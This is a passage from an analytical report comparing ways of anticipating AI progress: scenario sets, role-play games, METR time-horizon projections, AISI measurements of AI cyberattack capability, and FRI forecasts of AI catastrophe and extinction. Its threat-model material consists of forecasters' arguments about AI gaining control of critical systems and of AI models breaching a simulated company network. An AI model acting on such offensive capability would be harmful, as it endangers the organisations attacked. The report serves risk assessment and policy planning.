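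The two failures suggest three changes. The department could open the scheme to young people who have never had an office job, because they lose out in both futures. It could choose the courses each year based on the vacancies employers are advertising, instead of fixing the subjects now. It could also agree with the Treasury on a trigger, an observable sign fixed in advance that starts a review or an action. For example, a 30% fall in entry-level vacancies over a year might release extra money. Officials can make all three changes without deciding which future is more likely, but they can't tell from the exercise how much money to hold in reserve.

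Alongside stress-testing, the office recommends backcasting, in which officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. It also recommends testing a plan against a shock, such as the discovery that agreed safety checks don't work because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses.

The Government Office for Science describes one real use of the scenarios, by the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there assumed AI would be highly capable and reinterpreted the other uncertainties for health. Global cooperation, for example, became the question of whether the UK builds its own medical AI or buys it from abroad. The officials tested the adapted scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators and academics, then revised them based on the coded transcripts. The published account mentions no health policy that changed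 as a result.

The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It left out both scenarios in which progress slows, reasoning that the question for health is how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That makes sense if officials want to see the health system under pressure. But they didn't test what happens if a hospital trust reorganises itself around AI that arrives late or works badly, which is a realistic possibility for a public IT project.

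### A European set, with governments in the story

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same technique on a larger scale. Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that they thought were reasonably independent of one another. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations.

They defined the nine much more precisely than the British team defined its scales. Automated AI research, for instance, means AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A narrow American lead means the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This precision lets someone check later which of the answers turned out to be yes.

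The centre also published some of the combinations it rejected, and its reasons vary in strength. It rejected a world with a clear front-runner at least a year ahead of everyone, a narrow American lead over China and no international treaty. That combination is nearly contradictory if the front-runner is American. The centre also rejected an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because the researchers doubted that governments would treat AI as a top security priority unless AI was already speeding up its own development. That political claim is debatable, and it removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that growing capabilities were already driving arms-race dynamics.

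The researchers also excluded a third kind of world, in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) are available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said such a world was not unlikely, but they left it out because misuse was more relevant to policymakers and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios small.

*Advanced AI*, published in July 2025 by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, presents five scenarios called The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. *Advanced AI* tells each story in short, dated episodes and gives most of them two endings.

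In The Plateau, developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose patience. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful tools. In the second it succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model with safeguards against malicious changes, and a group of researchers breaks them by December 2027. Criminals use the modified models for a wave of automated hacking that cripples retailers and local governments. The two endings diverge only at the result of the training run, which gives officials a specific event to watch for.

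Governments act throughout these stories. In the second ending of The Plateau, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. Because the stories already include government responses, the set is less suitable than the British one for testing a new policy from scratch. It is better for showing how late a policy might come, since governments impose the ban only after the dangerous models are online and nobody can recall them.

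Scenarios with specific dates can also become visibly outdated. In The Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas the British report of June 2026 describes dramatic advances since 2023 and increasingly autonomous systems. A plateau could still come later, but the published timetable already looks wrong. The numbers the centre attached to each scenario partly remedy this, because readers can compare them with what developers actually do. For example, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in The Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off.

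The centre recruited 20 experts and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry, while the British office took advice from staff at Google DeepMind and IBM. But the two projects also drew on Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who led the writing of the OECD paper with four possible trajectories to 2030. Both advised the centre, and each helped with one of the British sets. All three organisations include a slowdown and a take-off, but the overlap in contributors makes this weak evidence that these are the right futures to consider.

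### Letting players create the future

In a role-play exercise, participants rather than a scenario writer decide what each government and company does, and the outcome depends on their choices. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher who advised the British team in 2023, has argued that role-play is a promising and neglected way to explore AI futures.

In a typical game, some teams represent the American and Chinese governments and others represent AI companies. A facilitator describes the starting position. Each team then decides privately how to spend its resources over the next year or two, perhaps on more capable systems, safety research or espionage, and teams may bargain with one another. The facilitator works out the consequences, often using dice where the result is uncertain, and announces the new state of the world before the next round.

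In a role-play exercise, an arms race can begin even though neither team wanted one. A team playing a company may plan to delay a new system for six months of safety tests, then cut the tests to two months when it hears that a rival is about to launch. The rival may then drop its own tests. A scenario writer could describe the same race, but she would have to assume that it happens. Players also do things that no author had thought of, and a civil servant who spends an afternoon playing a Chinese minister may notice objections to a British proposal that she would otherwise have missed.

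Avin and his colleagues developed the best-known game of this kind, Intelligence Rising. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two co-authors drew on 43 games held over four years. They reported that races between the teams were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

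These findings are plausible, but they come from facilitators describing a game they helped design. If the rules make advanced AI arrive quickly and give the winner a large advantage, sensible players will race. Their choice reflects the game's incentives, and it is evidence about the real world only if the rules are realistic. The participants may also differ from the people they represent. A group of European researchers may well be more willing to sign a treaty than the officials who would negotiate it, or more willing to break one because it is only a game.

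RAND has run a different type of exercise, in which players act as senior American security officials responding to a sudden crisis over advanced AI. The aim is to find out what officials would need to know and which plans they would wish they had made. In such exercises, the briefing can shape the results as much as the rules do. Participants in the 2024 policy exercises that Sarma and colleagues describe were sensitive to wording, so changing one page of the briefing may change the advice the same people give.

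There is some evidence that role-play can predict decisions. In the early 2000s the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes, such as strikes and hostile takeovers, and asked how each had ended. When students acted out the parties, they reached the real decision about 60% of the time. People who only read the description and gave their opinion were right about half as often. But there were few disputes, the parties and their options were clear, and each dispute had already produced a decision. In a crisis over advanced AI, nobody knows what the systems will be able to do or even who will be involved. Green's results are a reason to take role-play seriously as a way of anticipating how people will react to each other, but they are little evidence of whether it can anticipate the technology.

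### Vivid stories without probabilities

Scenarios work by making a possible future easy to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, because every detail has to be right, but it may make the scenario seem more likely.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event could not be more likely than the first group's, which included a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied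 a cause, which made the story easier to believe. AI scenarios contain many such causal links, such as a data shortage leading to a market crash or an arms race leading to a neglected safety test.

A small study for the 2023 British scenarios provides similar evidence. Researchers showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks tangible and easy to imagine but the opportunities harder to grasp and value. However, the office had deliberately excluded largely benign futures, so participants read about more vivid risks than vivid benefits. The study can't separate the effect of vividness from that of the selection.

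Both teams chose their scenarios for variety or relevance, so the share that contain serious trouble doesn't measure how likely trouble is. A minister who reads five scenarios and finds serious trouble in four of them may wrongly conclude that it is 80% likely. Both teams warn that their stories are not predictions, but she can't work out the actual likelihood from that warning.

The minister also has to set priorities. If a policy works in every scenario, she can adopt it without knowing how likely each scenario is. The Government Office for Science named three such "low regret" areas in its first set of scenarios: reducing bias in AI systems, improving people's skills and strengthening international cooperation. But most policies that cost a lot pay off in some futures and waste money in others, and she can't judge from a list of possible futures whether the gamble is worth taking.

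Supporters of scenarios reply that assigning probabilities to them would narrow attention too early. An official who reads that one future has a 50% chance and another only 5% may stop preparing for the second, even if it would do far more damage. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because its researchers wanted policymakers to understand each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. The UK government paper of 2023 calls quantitative forecasts "a limited tool" because they rest on assumptions, can draw on too narrow a range of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress.

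Scenarios also depend on assumptions and on small groups of experts, and their errors are harder to spot because there is no number to check. The same British paper also states likelihoods in words, calling it "almost certain" that the leading models will improve over the next few years and "highly likely" that only a few companies will build them in the near future.

The claim about narrowing attention is more plausible, but neither organisation reports having tested it. A proper test would be to give two groups of officials the same scenarios, with probabilities for only one group, and compare their plans. The health department's experience is the closest thing to evidence in the British material, and it doesn't support the reply. Its officials had no published likelihoods but still narrowed the set from five scenarios to three, leaving out both slowdowns. Users who are given no probabilities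 may supply their own, which nobody else can examine.

The best argument against assigning probabilities to these scenarios is that they are not rival outcomes whose chances add up to 100%, since the British office expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Each scenario, taken literally, also contains so many details that its probability is close to zero. But these objections apply to whole scenarios. The three technological trajectories don't overlap in the same way, so a forecaster could reasonably estimate the probability that AI progress will have slowed by 2030. She could also estimate the probability of a single feature of a scenario, such as unemployment at the level of a recession.

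An official often doesn't need a precise probability to make a decision. Suppose a £1 billion reserve for the retraining scheme would save £5 billion if something like Transformation Economy happened, and nothing otherwise. The reserve pays for itself on average if the chance of that is above 20%. An official who thinks the chance is between 30% and 60% can therefore set the money aside, but one whose range is 5% to 40% needs a better forecast first.

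## Projecting AI capabilities from measured trends

Trend projection means measuring how fast AI has progressed so far and calculating what it will be able to do by a given date if that rate holds, rises or falls. The result is a dated, numerical forecast that anyone can later compare with events. But the measured rate depends on which tests the analyst chooses, and it will change if whatever has been driving progress runs out.

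### Four trajectories to 2030

Besides consulting experts and reviewing the literature for its working paper on AI progress to 2030, the OECD team collected trends in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and in the computing power, data and money that go into AI systems, up to October 2025. Its four trajectories differ in what AI could do by 2030:

- Progress Stalls: AI quickly does many tasks that would take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking.
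- Progress Slows: AI does well-defined tasks that would take people hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- Progress Continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that would take people a month, with only broad directions.
- Progress Accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own, though most robots still lag behind people.

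To add detail, the team used nine capability indicators that the OECD had developed with more than 50 outside experts. The indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking (how well a system judges its own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, with level 5 equivalent to human performance. In late 2024 the leading systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

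The indicators are a useful reminder that AI doesn't improve at everything at once, so office work and warehouse work may change at different times. But they don't help with extrapolation, because the OECD first published them in mid-2025, so the team had no past scores to extend, and because a step from level 2 to level 3 need not be as large as one from 4 to 5. The team instead used a measure called the time horizon for its numerical projections.

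### What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of computing tasks, and times them. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

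P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.83. For a task that takes a person eight hours, the formula gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of success. A system can therefore succeed at some tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

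According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours. The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

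The average also obscures differences between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. So an employer could run it ten times on a two-hour task and never get a usable answer.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after t months is

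H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. To find when the horizon will reach a given length H, rearrange the formula to t = d × log2(H/H0).

METR put the highest 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the rate the OECD used, it would reach a working month in 40 months, around September 2029. If it doubles every four months, it would take 23 months, until about April 2028.

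An error in the starting value usually matters less than an error in the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by about eight months at the slower rate and five at the faster one, compared with the 17 months between the forecasts at the two rates.

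The projected date also depends on how a month of work is defined. The OECD stopped its projections at 43,830 minutes because the team thought the measure stops being useful for tasks longer than a month. This is a calendar month, including nights and weekends, and someone working normal hours would need more than four months to work that long. Using a calendar month instead of a working month moves the seven-month projection from September 2029 to December 2030.

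The team gave each trajectory its own rule for the doubling time. The last column below applies these rules to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025.

| Trajectory | OECD's rule | 80% horizon for software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | About 12 hours |
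| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | About 140 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a calendar month |

Under the acceleration rule, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on. However many there are, they add up to less than 70 months, so the rule, taken literally, makes the horizon infinite by the middle of 2031. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the limit would be 23 months, which is why the OECD team found that this trajectory could arrive in 2027. At 3%, it could arrive in 2034. The team calls its choice of 10% "relatively arbitrary", so the date depends mostly on that choice.

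The paper's text gives GPT-5's 50% time horizon as 217 minutes, while its table gives 137. The figure in the text looks like a slip. METR's figure at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the table is right. A projection that started from 217 minutes and assumed a seven-month doubling time would put every date nearly five months too early.

The seven-month doubling time applies only to software tasks. The OECD took rates for six other kinds of task from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Systems that operate a computer by looking at the screen had a 50% horizon of 1.8 minutes and a doubling time of four months. Tesla's self-driving software had a horizon of 93 minutes and a doubling time of 20 months. At these rates, after five years the horizon for computer use would double 15 times, to more than a calendar month, while the horizon for self-driving would double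 three times, to about 12 hours. METR warns that the data for many of these tasks are weaker than its own software data, but a transport ministry would still be unwise to base its plans on the trend for coding.

### After the OECD's cut-off

In January, three months after the OECD's evidence ended, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The 50% horizon had still doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the 89-day rate, a projection from May 2026 would put the horizon at one working month in the autumn of 2027.

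Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old ones, METR had estimated doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. Progress had sped up on both sets of tasks, but the difference between a figure from 2025 and one from 2026 is partly due to the change in tasks.

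The OECD's projections for software now look slow. In its Progress Stalls scenario, the 80% horizon never rises above 52 minutes, but METR's figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates rules both give only a little over an hour for that month. The new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If GPT-5's 80% horizon needed the same correction, the May figure would still be nearly twice what the acceleration rule gives. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD's illustration allows.

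The recent figures are also the least certain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even this expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do almost everything in it. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

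METR released harder tests in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on how well AI can do AI research. The new tests included much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when AI systems had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful.

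### Britain's estimate for cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, a narrower skill that is closer to a specific harm. It has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a two-year spending plan, the first estimate implies an eightfold increase in task length and the second a 34-fold increase. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

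AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out a single model, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good test for a fluke in the existing data, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the same trend.

A different measure shows a smaller lead over the trend for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, but GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Both results suggest that progress in early 2026 was faster than expected, although how much faster depends on the index.

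AISI also builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. It spent five months building one called Zero Energy, which had stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. AISI wrote in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). But because the results went from all failures to all successes, they don't show how much harder a network the newer models could have broken into, so they can't be used to estimate a new doubling time.

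### Tests that become too easy

Analysts can't locate a model's 80% horizon on a saturated test, because they need tasks long enough for its success rate to fall below 80%. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so analysts could conclude only that its horizon was longer than those tasks. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Because of this limit, the published figures understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

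Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 2 minutes with GPT-4o to 26 minutes with GPT-5, which is almost exactly the range where progress is easier. This is a reason to distrust a projection based on those two models, but it doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

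The choice of tasks probably causes a larger bias. METR's standard suite consists mainly of tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Developers also find it easiest to train models on such tasks, for example in mathematics and structured coding, so the trend is based on the kind of work where AI should be improving fastest. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work.

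In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than the projections imply. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. This is some of the best available evidence against reading the benchmark as a measure of real work. However, it covers only a few months, and staff may give a better model harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. A projection from METR's trend probably exaggerates how soon AI will run a research project, but it may be about right for writing software to a clear specification.

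### Power, chips and money

Projecting a trend from time alone leaves out the resources developers need to sustain it. According to the OECD, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. One estimate suggests that this growth could continue to 2030, allowing training runs with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. One such run might need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with around 20 for all data centres in the United States.

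On that estimate, power would start to limit growth around 2030, and shortages of chips or data might do so at about the same time or slightly later. Investors could become unwilling to fund the growth sooner. The cost of the computing power for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. If that continued, a training run that cost £100 million in 2025 would cost about £17 billion in 2030.

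AI could keep improving even if computing power were limited, because developers also find ways to do more with the same amount. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. But some of the best efficiency gains work only in very large models, so a shortage of chips might slow these gains too.

The OECD team expected one source of growth to weaken in 2026, because developers had been increasing the computing power used to train models to reason tenfold each year and would soon be using all they had. Progress at Anthropic, at least, did not slow. In November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation there, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before,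 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

This is the mechanism behind Progress Accelerates, and the 1.9 figure is better evidence for it than employees' estimates of their own productivity. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but such estimates can be wrong. In a trial the OECD cites, experienced developers believed AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed them by about 20%. The 1.9 figure is also limited because it comes from one company over one year and describes benchmark scores.

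### From capability to harm

Even an accurate projection of AI capabilities doesn't show how people will use them. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but for a range of tasks users didn't prefer it to GPT-4o. Some experts told the OECD that most people never ask the kind of question that would show the improvement.

The risk of cyberattacks also depends on who has access to the models. AISI tested the two Astra models with their safeguards switched off, but a criminal who can use only the public version may get a refusal. The safeguards lose much of their value if someone steals a model or a rival releases an equally capable one without them.

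Defences vary even more, and Zero Energy had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. From these results, an official could therefore overestimate the danger to a bank with a good security team and underestimate it for a small council.

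Suppose criminals need 20 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack. A hospital that installs security fixes every 30 days is exposed for up to 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital's maximum exposure rises to 29 days. Another hospital that installs every fix within 12 hours is safe from this kind of attack in both cases. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. To forecast the harm, a health ministry needs to know how many of its hospitals wait a month, which it can find out without forecasting AI.

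## Probability forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Researchers ask people to estimate the probability of events that can't be predicted from trends in test scores, such as criminals using a new capability or, harder still, a disaster that has never happened. An organiser writes questions whose answers can eventually be looked up, recruits forecasters and collects their private estimates. The forecasters then debate and revise their estimates, and the organiser combines them into one number, which she grades once the outcome is clear. Rankings and scenarios lack this grading, which depends on how well she wrote the questions.

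### Writing a question that someone can settle

Forecasting questions tend to lose some of their importance as they become easier to settle. For example, "excessive concentration of power" is one of the OECD's ten priority risks, but nobody can give it a checkable probability, because people will still disagree in 2030 about whether it has happened. A forecaster could give one for "Will a single company receive more than half of the world's revenue from AI models in 2030?", provided that the organiser names the source of the figures in advance. But this question does not cover a government that uses AI to keep itself in power, which would be a worse kind of concentration.

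The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) spent about six months on definitions for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said it did this because earlier estimates of "AI risk" could not be compared, as they had covered anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. One question was when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. Its resolution rule, which sets out what counts as a yes and who decides, required the AI to do most of the writing with minimal human input.

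Some questions have no agreed test, so the organiser names a person to decide the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. This question is easy to resolve, but the answers are partly forecasts about Bostrom. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 but thinks Bostrom would take two years to be convinced should give a probability close to zero.

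In 2025, FRI gave its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the expected share of panelists choosing a description is different from the probability that it comes true.

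Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

so an answer of about 23% could come from someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at less than half that. It could also come from someone who misread the question and gave her own probability. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, which is hardly surprising, since the question ran to three and a half pages.

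FRI corrected the report but can't recover what each panellist meant. Karger argued in defence that people may still disagree in 2030 about which description came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. He also wanted to separate one stubborn person's opinion from what the experts as a group would conclude. In reply, titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored but wanted FRI to ask for the plain probability as well. Asking for both seems better, because an official would want to know the plain probability. FRI is right that its report had other findings, and this error doesn't affect them.

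The answer options were also open to criticism, because even the slow scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. A panellist who expected less progress than that had no option to choose.

### Who took part in the tournament, and how

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October, with 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate and related subjects. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people selected because their past forecasts on matters such as foreign elections or the price of gold had been unusually accurate. The others were experts, including about 30 on AI.

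FRI took participants through four stages. They first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

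FRI defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. It counted as extinction any outcome in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
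| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The MIT panel's figures for catastrophe by 2030 were far higher, at up to 21.5%, probably in large part because a $100 billion loss was enough to count as a catastrophe. Three more years of AI progress and a different answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. Quoting both figures in a briefing as "the chance of an AI catastrophe" would conflate two different events.

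The AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups put extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%, so the experts' estimates were not higher for every risk. The groups may have agreed on natural causes but not on AI because scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from.

The groups were also closer on AI's future capabilities than on its effects. Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters were more likely to think that regulation and caution would slow the use of powerful systems.

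In the team discussions that Hadshar summarises, those who thought extinction unlikely argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look dangerous. Their opponents replied that people would hand over control anyway because it would be much more efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places is a fair one against extinction, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, since most of the victims could live in cities.

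Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks.

### Four months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that brought together experts, for their knowledge, and superforecasters, for their skill with probabilities. The organisers hoped the two groups would reach similar estimates, but the article reports that they did not.

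Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. An official who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss would therefore get answers that differ by the same factor, depending on which group she believed. The superforecasters also moved away from the experts' estimate. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against making much of the change, since news about AI safety during those months could have caused it.

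Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

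Former participants gave more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted to talk on calls instead of in comment threads. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters had fewer experts left to argue with.

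A better format should bring people closer together if the original format was to blame, but it may not help much if people were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. FRI tried again in 2023 with a small group who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk, and their views also barely changed. This makes lack of time a less convincing explanation for the disagreement.

The two groups may also have differed from the start for reasons unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. But selection could also have made the groups more alike. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join, and three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks weren't serious. The medians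 therefore describe the people who stayed to the end and are a weaker guide to what AI experts in general believe.

### Small probabilities and the way people are asked

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked again. The new median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

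People who say 2% may often mean "very unlikely" without having a clear sense of the difference between 2% and one in a million. If so, the examples gave them a finer scale. But the examples may instead have pulled the answers down. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant that the risk was as low as the survey let them say, and that answer can't be converted into a probability.

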